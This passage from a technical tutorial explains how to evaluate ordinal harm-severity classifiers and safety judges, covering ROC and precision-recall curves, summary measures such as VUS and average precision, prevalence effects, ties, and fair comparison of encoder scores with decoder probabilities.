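| Labels that trigger an alert | A, misses | A, false alerts | B, misses | B, false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Moderate or severe | 5 | 100 | 18 | 60 |
| Low, moderate or severe | 0 | 275 | 15 | 140 |

If only the label "severe" triggers an alert, B misses 10 fewer texts than A and raises 10 more false alerts, so B is better when a miss is worse than a false alert. If A also alerts on "moderate", it misses 15 fewer texts than B does at B's best threshold, but raises 80 more false alerts. This is worthwhile when a miss is more than 80/15 = 5.3 times as bad as a false alert. So B is the better choice when a miss is between 1 and 5.3 times as bad as a false alert, and A is better above that. A is also better between 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, it is best to have no alerts.

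At this cut, A's AUROC is 0.949 and B's is 0.814, but their ROC curves cross. B is the better choice for a team whose weighting of false positives against false negatives puts its operating point where B's curve is higher.

The comparison changes if moderate texts also deserve an alert. When the labels "moderate" and "severe" trigger alerts, A misses 45 texts with 40 false alerts, and B misses 78 with 20. A has 33 fewer misses and 20 more false alerts, so it is better if a miss is more than about 0.6 times as bad as a false alert, which is probably true for almost any harm filter. If a miss is more than 3.5 times as bad, A should alert on "low" as well.

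The curve gives a general rule for when to lower a threshold. It pays as long as

(gain in true positive rate) / (gain in false positive rate) > (negatives × cost of a false alert) / (positives × cost of a miss)

At the "severe" cut there are 950/50 = 19 negatives per positive. If A alerts on "moderate" as well as "severe" predictions, its true positive rate rises by 0.50 and its false positive rate by 0.095, which gives the next segment of its ROC curve a slope of 5.3. Each additional true positive then brings 19/5.3 = 3.6 additional false alerts, so the change is worthwhile when a miss is more than 3.6 times as bad as a false alert.

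The number of negatives per positive should come from real use, not from a balanced test set. If severe texts are 1% of the total instead of 5%, with the other levels in the same proportions, the systems and their curves stay the same, but the range in which B is better changes. B was better when one miss counted as much as 1 to 5.3 false alerts, and it is now better when one miss counts as much as 5.2 to 28. As with any other threshold, the evaluator should choose the operating point on validation data.

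A team rarely knows exactly how many false alerts are as bad as one missed threat, but it can often say that the number is above one and probably above ten. That is enough to make the choice here at both cuts. Waegeman, De Baets and Boullart (2008), in *ROC analysis in ordinal regression learning*, add that the relative harm of different errors often changes after training, and a curve lets a team pick a new operating point without building a new model.

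### One number for the whole scale

Three curves per system are manageable, but people comparing ten systems want a single number for each. Waegeman and colleagues extend AUROC from pairs of texts to longer sequences. Their measure is the probability that the scores correctly order a set of texts drawn at random, one from each level. With two levels this is AUROC, and with three it equals the volume under a surface whose axes are the three levels' true positive rates, hence the name volume under the ROC surface (VUS).

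The chance value is 1/*K*!, because random scores are equally likely to produce any of the *K*! orders. This is 1/2 for two levels, 1/6 for three and 1/24 for four, so a VUS of 0.5 is no better than chance with two levels but fairly good with five. With three levels, a system that separates severe texts perfectly but can't tell the other two levels apart has a VUS of 0.5, because it gets the order right half the time.

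Ordinary AUROCs can also be averaged in several ways, all with a chance value of 0.5. One takes the mean over the *K* − 1 cuts, and another the mean over all pairs of levels. A third pools every pair of texts with different levels and takes the share in the right order, which is often called the C index. Gneiting and Walz propose a fourth, the coefficient of predictive ability (CPA), which is a mean over the cuts that weights each cut in proportion to its number of positives times its number of negatives. Pooling all pairs of texts and weighting each pair by how many levels apart its texts are gives the same figure.

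The table gives all five for A and B, with ties split at random.

| Measure | Chance | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume under the surface | 0.042 | 0.370 | 0.203 |
| Mean over cuts | 0.5 | 0.925 | 0.762 |
| Mean over pairs of levels | 0.5 | 0.856 | 0.722 |
| C index | 0.5 | 0.880 | 0.717 |
| CPA | 0.5 | 0.913 | 0.743 |

A scores well ahead of B on every measure, but B is the better choice for severe alerts over a plausible range of relative weights for missed alerts and false alarms. The measures don't show this because they average over cuts, which hides what happens at one point on one curve.

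One weak boundary can make VUS low, and the total doesn't show which boundary is weak. The treatment of ties also matters more for VUS than for AUROC. The original formula counts a sequence only if its scores strictly increase. With four hard labels, that happens only when all four texts are labeled correctly, so A's VUS would be the product of its four recalls, 0.90 × 0.53 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.096. Evaluators should therefore use VUS only with graded scores.

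VUS also assumes that scores rise with the level. Zhang, Inácio and de Carvalho (2025), in *The underlap coefficient as a measure of a biomarker's discriminatory ability*, object that this can hide useful medical markers, such as one that is highest in the middle stage of a disease. Their alternative, the underlap coefficient, measures how little the groups' score distributions overlap and ignores their order. For a harm score the assumption is a strength, because a measure for ordinal labels should penalise a score that ranks moderate threats above severe ones, even if it separates them cleanly.

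The C index pools all pairs, so it mostly reflects the common levels. In the invented test set, 44% of the pairs consist of a harmless and a low text, and only 2% of a moderate and a severe one. Waegeman and colleagues searched for good linear models on housing prices grouped into five unequal levels. The two rarest levels contributed only 640 pairs, compared with more than 15,000 from the two most common, and the models that did best on pooled pairs were mainly good at ordering the common levels. The measures that average over cuts or pairs of levels followed VUS more closely than the C index did. The search also found a large trade-off between ranking measures and both accuracy and mean absolute error, so a developer who tunes for one kind should expect to do worse on the other.

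Averaging over pairs of levels counts rare levels as much as common ones, but it also gives easy and hard distinctions equal weight. For A, the comparison of harmless and severe texts (0.991) counts as much as that of moderate and severe ones (0.728). The average only makes sense if it uses one score that runs along the scale. *A new approach in model selection for ordinal target variables* (Ballante, Uberti and Figini, 2020) gives a toy example with 20 items on three levels and two models that make one error each. One model puts a level-3 item at level 1, and the other puts a level-2 item there. Both have an accuracy of 0.950 and a multi-class AUC of 0.956, although the first model's mean squared error is four times as large. That AUC was designed for unordered classes. If the predicted level serves as the score, the mean over pairs of levels is 0.938 for the first model and 0.976 for the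 second, so this mean does distinguish the two models.

The mean over cuts is the easiest to explain and counts every cut equally, whether or not the cuts matter equally in use. CPA weights cuts by how evenly they split the texts, so on the invented test set "at least low" has a weight of 0.55 and "severe" only 0.12. The low weight on "severe" makes CPA a poor fit for a harm filter. CPA is more attractive for scales with many values because it then approaches a familiar statistic, (Spearman's correlation + 1) / 2, and equals it if no two items have the same true value. The correlation of 0.034 for the physics essays corresponds to a CPA of about 0.52, which is close to chance.

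The weights in CPA depend only on the true labels, so they are the same for every system on a test set. Giudici, Schrader and colleagues (2025), in *A Multiclass ROC Curve*, instead derive the weights from each model's predicted probabilities. They combine one-versus-rest curves, each of which compares one level with all others and so ignores the order. In their test on companies' credit ratings, one model's weights were 0.21 for the middle rating BBB and 0.013 for the worst class, though a lender probably cares most about the worst class. Two models with different weights are also scored by different measures.

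If a team needs a single number, the most defensible choice is a weighted mean of the areas under the curves, with the weights chosen in advance, because readers can see how much each cut counts. For a filter that acts only on "moderate or worse", the team can give that cut a weight of 1 and the others 0, which leaves a single curve.

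## Precision-recall curves when serious levels are rare

An ROC curve measures false alerts as a share of all negative texts. When negative texts far outnumber positive ones, a false positive rate of a few percent can mean that most alerts are wrong. A precision-recall curve shows this directly because it plots precision, the share of alerts that are correct, against recall.

### Building the curves and the average precision

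The evaluator again lowers the threshold one label at a time and counts the flagged texts at each step. At the "at least moderate" cut, for example, A labels 145 texts "moderate" or "severe", and 105 of them are among the 150 positive texts, so its precision is 105/145 = 0.724 and its recall is 105/150 = 0.700.

| Cut | Labels flagged | A, recall | A, precision | B, recall | B, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
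| At least moderate | 3 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.267 | 0.800 |
| | 2 and 3 | 0.700 | 0.724 | 0.480 | 0.783 |
| | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.967 | 0.446 | 0.567 | 0.486 |
| | all | 1.000 | 0.150 | 1.000 | 0.150 |
| Severe | 3 | 0.400 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| | 2 and 3 | 0.900 | 0.310 | 0.640 | 0.348 |
| | 1, 2 and 3 | 1.000 | 0.154 | 0.700 | 0.200 |
| | all | 1.000 | 0.050 | 1.000 | 0.050 |

Average precision (AP) is the usual summary of the curve. The documentation of scikit-learn's *average_precision_score* defines it as

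AP = Σₙ (*R*ₙ − *R*ₙ₋₁) × *P*ₙ

where *R*ₙ and *P*ₙ are the recall and precision at the *n*th threshold. Each precision therefore counts in proportion to the positives that its threshold adds. For A at the "at least moderate" cut, the sum is 0.200 × 1.000 + 0.500 × 0.724 + 0.267 × 0.446 + 0.033 × 0.150 = 0.686.

| Cut | Prevalence | A, AP | B, AP | A, AUROC | B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least low | 0.30 | 0.785 | 0.574 | 0.892 | 0.723 |
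| At least moderate | 0.15 | 0.686 | 0.487 | 0.934 | 0.749 |
| Severe | 0.05 | 0.437 | 0.401 | 0.949 | 0.814 |

AUROC rises and AP falls for both systems from the top row to the bottom. Most of the fall in AP comes from the drop in prevalence. If a system ranks texts at random, its precision is about equal to the prevalence at every threshold, so the chance line is at 0.30 for the first cut and 0.05 for the last. An AP of 0.437 is well above chance for severe texts, but would be poor for a cut that half the texts pass.

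### Joining the points

AP treats the curve as a series of steps. Many programs instead measure the area under straight lines drawn between the points, which gives too high a figure. Davis and Goadrich (2006) explain why in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*. Between two thresholds, true and false positives increase at a steady rate, but precision is a ratio of those counts, so it drops along a curve below the straight line.

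"The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves" gives an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. One threshold gives 5 true and 5 false positives, and the next gives 10 and 30, so each additional true positive brings five false ones on average. Interpolating at 7 true positives gives 15 false positives and a precision of 7/22 = 0.32, but a straight line between the two points on the precision-recall curve would give 0.40. The error grows with the distance between points. In the paper's most extreme case, the area under the curve is 0.031 with correct interpolation and 0.50 with a straight line.

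Ordinal labels are especially prone to this error, because four labels give at most four points on the curve. The table shows the results of three methods at the "severe" cut. The last method starts the curve at a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, as some programs do.

| Method | A | B | Always "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps (AP) | 0.437 | 0.401 | 0.050 |
| Correct curve between points | 0.489 | 0.419 | 0.050 |
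| Straight lines | 0.601 | 0.553 | 0.525 |

With straight lines, a classifier that ignores the text scores 0.525, more than either A or B scores with the other two methods.

The choice of software can therefore change the result of a comparison. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, ran ten programs that compute the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) on the same data. For one classifier of blood cells, which gave only yes-or-no answers, the programs returned six different AUPRC values between 0.416 and 0.684. In a competition to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of the 13 teams came first, tenth or last depending on the program. Most of the programs agreed on AUROC. The researchers recommend not joining points on the precision-recall curve with straight lines, and naming the program, its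 version and its method in any report.

### Why A and B are nearly level on severe texts

At the "severe" cut, A leads B by 0.135 in AUROC but by only 0.036 in AP, and with 50 severe texts the AP gap could easily be due to chance. Both measures average a value over the positive texts, so comparing these values shows why the two gaps differ. For AUROC, the value is the share of negatives with a lower score than the positive text (ties count half). For AP, it is the precision at the threshold that first flags the text.

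| Label given to a severe text | A, texts | A, AUROC value | A, AP value | B, texts | B, AUROC value | B, AP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 20 | 0.995 | 0.667 | 30 | 0.989 | 0.600 |
| Moderate | 25 | 0.942 | 0.310 | 2 | 0.958 | 0.348 |
| Low | 5 | 0.803 | 0.154 | 3 | 0.895 | 0.200 |
| None | 0 | – | – | 15 | 0.426 | 0.050 |

B gives its top label to 30 severe texts and A to only 20, and severe texts with the top label contribute far more to AP than any others. In AUROC, a severe text that A labels "moderate" counts almost as much as one it labels "severe", because 850 of the 950 negatives still rank below it. In AP it counts less than half as much, because A also labels 90 negatives "moderate".

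By contrast, the 15 severe texts that B marked "none" account for 92% of the gap between B's AUROC and a perfect 1, but only 48% of the gap in AP. A severe text far down the list already adds little to AP, so moving it to the very bottom lowers AP only slightly more.

### Precision at other prevalences

Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, writes precision in terms of the two ROC rates and the class ratio:

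precision = TPR / (TPR + FPR × negatives / positives)

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Like the row shares of a confusion matrix, these rates need not change with prevalence, so the evaluator can vary the ratio alone. The table applies the formula to the "at least moderate" cut, where both systems flag everything they label "moderate" or "severe". A has a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.047, and B has a TPR of 0.48 and an FPR of 0.024.

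| Prevalence | A, precision | B, precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 15% | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 5% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 1.5% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.15% | 0.02 | 0.03 |

At a prevalence of 1.5%, 100,000 messages include 1,500 that are moderate or severe. A flags 1,050 of them and about 4,600 messages that are neither.

Serious cases can be rarer than that. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Better Respond to Mental Health Crises*, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users talk to it about suicide in a given week and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The shares of messages are probably smaller than these shares of users. Even at 0.15%, if a detector caught every case and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, 13% of its alerts would be correct. If it wrongly flagged 0.5%, 23% would be correct. Telling these two detectors apart takes thousands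 of negative test cases. OpenAI warns in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that small differences in measurement can change the reported figures significantly when events are this rare.

Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, shows how to report precision when harmful messages are more common in the test set than in use. The study, which a software company commissioned, tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse. About half of the test messages were harmful, and all were synthetic. On English messages about social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), precision was 95.7%. The service flagged 92.5% of the harmful messages and 4.3% of the harmless ones. At those rates, precision would be about 18% if 1% of messages were harmful. Tuzhykov reports a more cautious figure, 8.3%, using the lower end of the interval for recall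 and the upper end of the interval for the false positive rate.

This caution matters most when a system makes no false alerts in the test. On gambling harm, the service flagged no harmless messages, so its estimated precision is 100% at any prevalence, but the cautious figure at 1% prevalence is 20%. The same problem affects A's label "severe", which A gave to 30 texts, all of them at least moderate. With no false alerts among 850 negatives, the 95% Wilson interval for the false positive rate extends up to 0.45%. At a prevalence of 1.5%, a rate that high would lower precision from 100% to 40%.

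AP also depends on prevalence. When prevalence drops from 15% to 1.5% and the rates stay the same, A's AP at the "at least moderate" cut falls from 0.686 to 0.310 and B's from 0.487 to 0.132. AP values are therefore not comparable between test sets with different prevalences, or between two cuts of the same test set. Even so, a perfect ranking has an AP of 1 at any prevalence, as *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), on a rare heart condition, points out.

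Dividing AP by the prevalence shows how far a model improves on random ranking, and *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) uses it this way, calling it an enrichment ratio. The ratio does not make test sets comparable, however. A's ratio is 4.6 at a prevalence of 15% and 20.7 at 1.5%, with the same error rates. In the simulations in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024), Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues tried subtracting the prevalence, dividing by it and rescaling the range, and none of these removed the dependence on prevalence. The effect of prevalence on the area varies with the shape of each system's curve, so no single correction fits all systems.

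It is better to recompute the whole curve for the prevalence expected in use. Williams tested this on simulated data, using the formula and a balanced test set to predict the curve for a set with ten negatives per positive. The prediction closely matched the curve measured on such a set. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends choosing a test set that gives precise estimates of the two rates, then calculating precision for each class ratio of interest. For an ordinal scale, the weights for each level also adjust for prevalence, and they correct the mix of levels on each side of the cut.

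### Does imbalance favour precision-recall?

Many researchers hold that precision-recall curves are the right tool whenever positives are rare. Davis and Goadrich made the best-known case for this view by comparing two cancer-detection algorithms on a data set with very few positives. Both ROC curves looked close to ideal, because with so many negatives, a large change in the number of false positives barely changes the false positive rate. The precision-recall curves showed much room for improvement and a clear lead for one algorithm.

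They also gave an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives in which the system with the lower AUROC had the larger area under the precision-recall curve. The first system had an AUROC of 0.813 and a precision-recall area of 0.514, while the second had 0.875 and 0.038. The first system had ranked over half of the positives near the top.

In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated two classifiers with the same AUROC of 0.8, one of which was much better among its top-ranked items. Only the precision-recall area distinguished them. At one point on the weaker classifier's ROC curve, 500 true positives came with 160 false positives when the classes were balanced and with 1,600 when there were ten times as many negatives as positives. The ROC curve was the same in both cases. They also tested programs that search for a certain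 type of gene, using a data set with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. The program with the best AUROC, 0.886, had a precision-recall area of 0.054, about half that of a program with an AUROC of 0.772.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reply that imbalance is the wrong reason to choose between the two areas. They prove that

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR]

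AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × E[FPR / share of all items flagged]

where both averages run over the scores of the positives. The areas differ, apart from the fixed prevalence, in that AUPRC divides each false positive rate by the share of items that the system flags at that threshold. Near the top of the ranking this share is small, so false positives there count for more.

Suppose a system ranks ten texts, and the three positives are in places 2, 5 and 10. Swapping the texts in places 1 and 2 corrects one misordered pair, as does swapping those in places 9 and 10. Either swap raises AUROC from 0.476 to 0.524, but the first raises AP from 0.40 to 0.57 and the second raises it only to 0.41.

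They argue that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes are worse. They recommend AUROC when the use is unknown or when misses are worse than false alerts, as in cancer screening, because a screening threshold is low and mistakes among the highest scores don't change who is missed. They recommend AUPRC when false alerts are worse, as when a laboratory can test only the most promising molecules.

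They also warn that improving a model to raise AUPRC can favor groups with higher prevalence. In their simulations, 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive. When they improved a model step by step to raise AUPRC, the ranking improved mainly in the first group, and in one version it got worse in the second. Improving the model to raise AUROC helped both groups. On four real data sets the effect was mild, and it was mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. A filter that serves several languages could have this problem if harmful traffic is much more common in some languages than in others.

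McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 stating that AUPRC is better under imbalance. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make that claim. The most common source was Davis and Goadrich, who argued that the curve is more informative, but not that its area is better for choosing a model.

Richardson and colleagues agree that imbalance doesn't inflate AUROC. To measure performance at the top of the ranking, they suggest a partial AUROC, which covers only false positive rates up to a limit such as 0.1 and is rescaled so that chance is still 0.5. On the "severe" cut, this gives 0.784 for A and 0.771 for B. The gap nearly closes, as it does with AP, even though partial AUROC does not depend on prevalence. This supports the critics' view that AP narrows the gap because it concentrates on the top of the ranking, not because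 it corrects for imbalance.

AUROC still depends on the mix of levels on each side of a cut. Richardson and colleagues show that it rises if the added negatives are all easy, as harmless texts are at the "severe" cut. If the invented test set had ten times as many harmless texts, A's AUROC would rise from 0.949 to 0.985 and its AP would fall from 0.437 to 0.368.

The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. A moderator needs to know the precision at the prevalence found in use, which an ROC curve does not show. The system with the larger AP, however, is not necessarily the better one. For severe threats, where a miss is usually worse than a false alert, following McDermott and colleagues' advice means using AUROC, and A's is much higher. But the ROC curves cross, so B is the better choice over a range of weightings of misses against false alerts, which AUROC does not show.

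### Recall at a fixed limit

A team that knows the lowest precision or the highest false positive rate it will accept can report each system's recall within that limit instead of choosing between areas under the curves. The table gives this recall for severe texts, using the thresholds that the four labels allow.

| Limit | A, recall | B, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of at least 60% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
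| Precision of at least 30% | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| False positive rate of at most 5% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate of at most 11% | 0.90 | 0.64 |

Which system is better depends on whether the limit is set on precision or on the false positive rate. A precision limit is closer to what moderators experience, but it depends on prevalence. If severe texts were 1% of the texts instead of 5%, neither system could reach a precision of 30% at any threshold. A limit on the false positive rate carries over between test sets as long as the negatives are similar, but it can be far too loose for rare harms. At a prevalence of 1.5%, a system that catches every severe text but also flags 5% of the negatives has a precision of only 23%.

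Systems with nearly the same F1 can differ widely in recall when false positives are limited. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares a safety filter with prompted language models after setting each model's threshold to flag at most 5% of safe items. On users' requests, the filter and a DeepSeek model had F1 scores of 88.8% and 88.5%, but at the 5% limit the filter caught 78.6% of the harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. The prompted models' scores came from the probabilities of their verdict labels, so part of the gap may come from how well those probabilities rank items.

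Reasoning before answering can make that ranking worse. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the decoder Llama-3-8B to classify text as safe or unsafe. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the model caught 40.0% of unsafe items at a false positive rate of 1% when it answered directly, but 13.8% when it reasoned first. Reasoning generally raised accuracy in these tests, but it also pushed probabilities towards 0 and 1. In one example, the probability that a safe text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. When the model is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, a stricter threshold can't remove false alerts without also removing true ones. Averaging the scores from both modes recovered most of the benefits of each. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones need separate testing.

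If the system will show users only a yes or a no, McKinney and colleagues advise prioritizing the measures at the chosen threshold over the area under any curve.

Some teams have a limit on reading time instead of on errors. Suppose moderators read texts from the most severe predicted level down, in random order within each level. They find more of the severe texts with B than with A if they can read between 36 and 83 of the 1,000 texts, and more with A if they can read fewer than 36 or more than 83.

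## Comparing an encoder's regression score with a decoder's class probabilities

An encoder with a regression head returns one number per text, while a decoder returns class probabilities or only a label. Evaluators must convert these outputs before they can apply the same measure to both, and a careless conversion can make equally good models score differently or hide a real difference. Most of these mistakes are detectable in the published numbers.

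### Yes-or-no answers on a curve

In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) tested whether small encoders can replace large decoders as judges of harmful chatbot replies. They collected 563,216 prompt-reply pairs from 16 chatbots under four kinds of attack (single-turn prompts, decomposition, escalation and context manipulation). Seven decoder judges voted on whether each reply was harmful, and the majority vote became the training label for two encoders from Weller and colleagues' suite, with 150 million and 400 million parameters. The test used 42,899 replies from four recent chatbots to prompts from two public benchmarks, JailbreakBench and AILuminate.

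| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate judge (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0.743 | 0.792 | 0.767 |
| SorryBench judge (GPT-4o mini) | 0.585 | 0.888 | 0.706 |
| JailbreakBench judge (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.781 | 0.507 | 0.615 |
| Encoder, 150 million | 0.519 | 0.578 | 0.547 |
| Encoder, 400 million | 0.304 | 0.854 | 0.449 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.440 | 0.342 | 0.385 |
| Claude judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.190 | 0.994 | 0.319 |
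| Llama Guard 3 | 0.236 | 0.447 | 0.309 |
| StrongReject (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.172 | 0.900 | 0.289 |

The encoders ranked in the middle, but the smaller one processed up to 187 times as many conversations per second as Llama Guard 4.

Another table adds AUROC and average precision but covers only the replies on which the judges largely agreed. On these replies, the encoders look far better than several judges. The 150-million-parameter encoder has an AUROC of 0.988, compared with 0.858 for the JailbreakBench judge, 0.801 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.666 for Llama Guard 4.

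But these three judges answer only yes or no, so each has a single operating point. The ROC curve runs straight from (0, 0) to that point and straight on to (1, 1). Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proves that the area under such a curve is

AUROC = (recall + specificity) / 2

where specificity is 1 minus the false positive rate. The harmless replies in the high-agreement subset are those that no judge flagged, so no judge can raise a false alert and every judge's specificity is 1. The formula becomes (1 + recall) / 2. The JailbreakBench judge's recall of 0.716 gives 0.858, Llama Guard 3's 0.603 gives 0.801, and Llama Guard 4's 0.332 gives 0.666, exactly as published. StrongReject is the exception. Its recall of 0.931 would give 0.966, but its published AUROC is 0.997 because it returns a graded score.

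The average precision of a yes-or-no judge also follows from its operating point:

AP = recall × precision + (1 − recall) × prevalence

With a precision of 1 and a prevalence of 4.2%, the formula gives 0.728, 0.620 and 0.360 for the same three judges, against published values of 0.728, 0.619 and 0.360. The paper does not state the prevalence. The 4.2% comes from fitting the formula to the published values, and it reproduces them to within 0.001 for all six yes-or-no judges.

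So the published table sets one point per judge beside a full curve per encoder. We can put them on the same footing by reducing the encoders to their yes-or-no answers too, using their published precision and recall. (The paper lists two versions of each encoder, and the next table uses the ones marked NF.)

| System | Recall | Precision | Published AUROC | AUROC from yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
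| Encoder, 400 million | 0.750 | 0.984 | 0.993 | 0.875 |
| Encoder, 150 million | 0.688 | 0.956 | 0.988 | 0.843 |
| JailbreakBench judge | 0.716 | 1.000 | 0.858 | 0.858 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.603 | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.801 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.332 | 1.000 | 0.666 | 0.666 |

The smaller encoder goes from leading the JailbreakBench judge by 0.130 to trailing it by 0.015. Its average precision falls from 0.930 to 0.671, below the judge's 0.728. The encoders may still rank replies better than the judges would if the judges gave scores, but we can't tell from this table. The subset also favours the judges, because their votes determined which replies it contains.

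The same thing happens on the invented test set. At the "at least moderate" cut, system A has an AUROC of 0.934 when its four labels serve as the score. If those labels were merged into two, at least moderate or not, its AUROC would fall to 0.826 and its average precision from 0.686 to 0.552, although the underlying predictions would be the same.

A reader can spot an AUROC calculated from yes-or-no predictions by checking whether it equals the average of the system's recall and specificity. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) advises against calculating AUROC without predicted class scores. The best fix is to get graded scores from the decoder by reading its label probabilities. If that is impossible, the evaluator can plot the decoder as a single point and compare its recall with the encoder's at the same false positive rate. Muschelli suggests a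 similar comparison, and objects to drawing straight lines through the point because a yes-or-no system can't reach the other operating points on them.

### One level against the rest

Class probabilities can be used to draw a curve for each level, with that level as the positive class and all others as negatives. A single regression score gives poor curves for the middle levels, even when the score is perfect.

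Suppose a test has equal numbers of texts at levels 0 to 3, and an encoder's score always equals the true level. The AUROC for level 1 is the chance that a random level-1 text scores higher than a random text from another level. Only the level-0 texts, a third of the others, score lower, so the AUROC is 0.33 even though the encoder is perfect. The table also gives the result for a perfect score on the invented test set, where most texts are harmless.

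| Level treated as positive | Score *s*, balanced test | Score *s*, invented test set | Closeness to the level, either test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 none | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 low | 0.33 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 2 moderate | 0.67 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 3 severe | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An AUROC below 0.5 from a model with a low MAE clearly signals a problem. The problem is harder to notice on a natural sample, where an AUROC of 0.82 looks like an ordinary result for a difficult level. The decoder avoids this problem because its probability for "low" can fall again when a text is severe.

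Using the cuts "at least low", "at least moderate" and "severe" avoids the problem. The encoder's score is the right score to rank by at each cut, and a perfect encoder gets an area under the curve of 1 at all three. For the cut at level *k*, the decoder's matching score is the sum of its probabilities for level *k* and above.

Some teams need a curve for one middle level, for example because low-harm messages go to a separate queue. The encoder's score for level *k* should then be its closeness to *k*, −|*s* − *k*|, which is highest when *s* equals *k* and falls on both sides. On the invented test set, A's predicted level scores 0.712 for "low" when used directly and 0.716 as closeness. These figures are not interchangeable, because the best possible value is 0.824 for direct use and 1 for closeness.

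One-versus-rest curves have another weakness that affects both models. Giudici and colleagues note that each curve may have a different best threshold, and these thresholds may conflict. For example, a text could pass the thresholds for both "low" and "severe".

### Thresholds tuned for one model only

Jeon and colleagues tested thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9 on validation data and used the best one for each encoder. They did not adjust the judges this way. How much harm a judge counted as harmful depended on its prompt or training, and the judges differed widely. On the same replies, the Claude judge flagged 25.1% and Llama Guard 4 flagged 3.5%. The published precision, recall and flag rates imply that about 4.8% of the replies counted as harmful.

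The Claude judge's F1 of 0.319 is therefore a poor measure of how well it separates harmful replies from harmless ones. It found 99.4% of the harmful replies but flagged about five times as many replies as were harmful, which could be due to poor judgement or to a low threshold. F1 is also a poor guide for StrongReject, which had the lowest F1 in the table but a higher AUROC than any encoder on the high-agreement subset.

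A threshold tuned on validation data may not work well on other data. The two encoders had nearly the same AUROC (0.939 for the smaller and 0.929 for the larger), but at their thresholds, the smaller one flagged 4.8% of the test replies and the larger one 13.4%. Jeon and colleagues describe the two as complementary, one balanced and the other suited to catching as much as possible. Much of that difference may come from the thresholds, and a different threshold might make either encoder behave like the other.

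On an ordinal scale, the same mistake usually means comparing an encoder with fitted thresholds to a decoder whose answers are used unadjusted. Halving all of A's predictions made its MAE worse than B's, and refitting the thresholds reversed this, so a team that refits for only one model can unintentionally change which model scores better. The remedy is to fit the same number of thresholds for both models, on the same validation items and for the same measure. For the decoder, each threshold applies to the probability of "at least level *k*". The results before fitting are also worth reporting, because a team without labelled data will get those.

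If a decoder returns only labels, the evaluator has nothing to fit for the decoder. The evaluator can still move the encoder's threshold until both models flag the same share of the validation texts, and then compare their recall on the test set.

### Saturated probabilities and ties

Decoders often put nearly all of their probability on one level. The top probabilities for different examples then differ only in late decimal places, and rounding makes them equal. This happens when probabilities are stored to two decimals or in the compact number format bfloat16, which rounds any probability above about 0.998 to exactly 1.

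Suppose a test has 100 severe and 900 non-severe texts, and a decoder's rounded probability of "severe" is 1.00 for 60 of the severe texts and 30 of the non-severe ones. These ties involve 1,800 of the 90,000 pairs of a severe and a non-severe text, so they can change AUROC by at most 0.01 in either direction. They matter much more at strict thresholds. The strictest threshold that flags any text flags 30 of the 900 non-severe texts, or 3.3%, so if the team accepts a false positive rate of at most 1%, the decoder's recall is 0. An encoder whose scores are all different could have decent recall at that limit even if it isn't the better model.

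Statistics packages also differ in how they handle ties. The usual definition of the area under the curve counts a tied pair as half, and *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) uses it to compare algorithms. Muschelli ran a yes-or-no example with 169 people through several packages. Most returned 0.604, but one Stata command returned 0.364 because it gave no credit for ties, while another Stata command returned 0.604. An R package reported 0.604 but by default drew a curve with an area of 0.364. The difference matters most for the model with more ties, usually the decoder.

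To find out whether ties are a problem, count the distinct scores and the size of the largest tied group. The solution is to keep the decoder's log-probabilities at full precision and rank by the log odds of each cut:

log odds = log P(at least *k*) − log P(below *k*)

Log odds distinguish texts whose probabilities can round to the same value. For example, probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.999999 have log odds of 9.2 and 13.8. Recalibrating the rounded probabilities doesn't separate the texts, since equal scores stay equal. Repeated sampling can also produce ties, because 20 answers per text allow only 21 different scores at any cut.

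### Decimals against whole levels

An encoder's regression head can return 1.3, while a decoder that names a level returns 1 or 2. Comparing their errors directly can favour either model, depending on the measure. In the next example, rounding the encoder's scores would give the correct label for all four texts.

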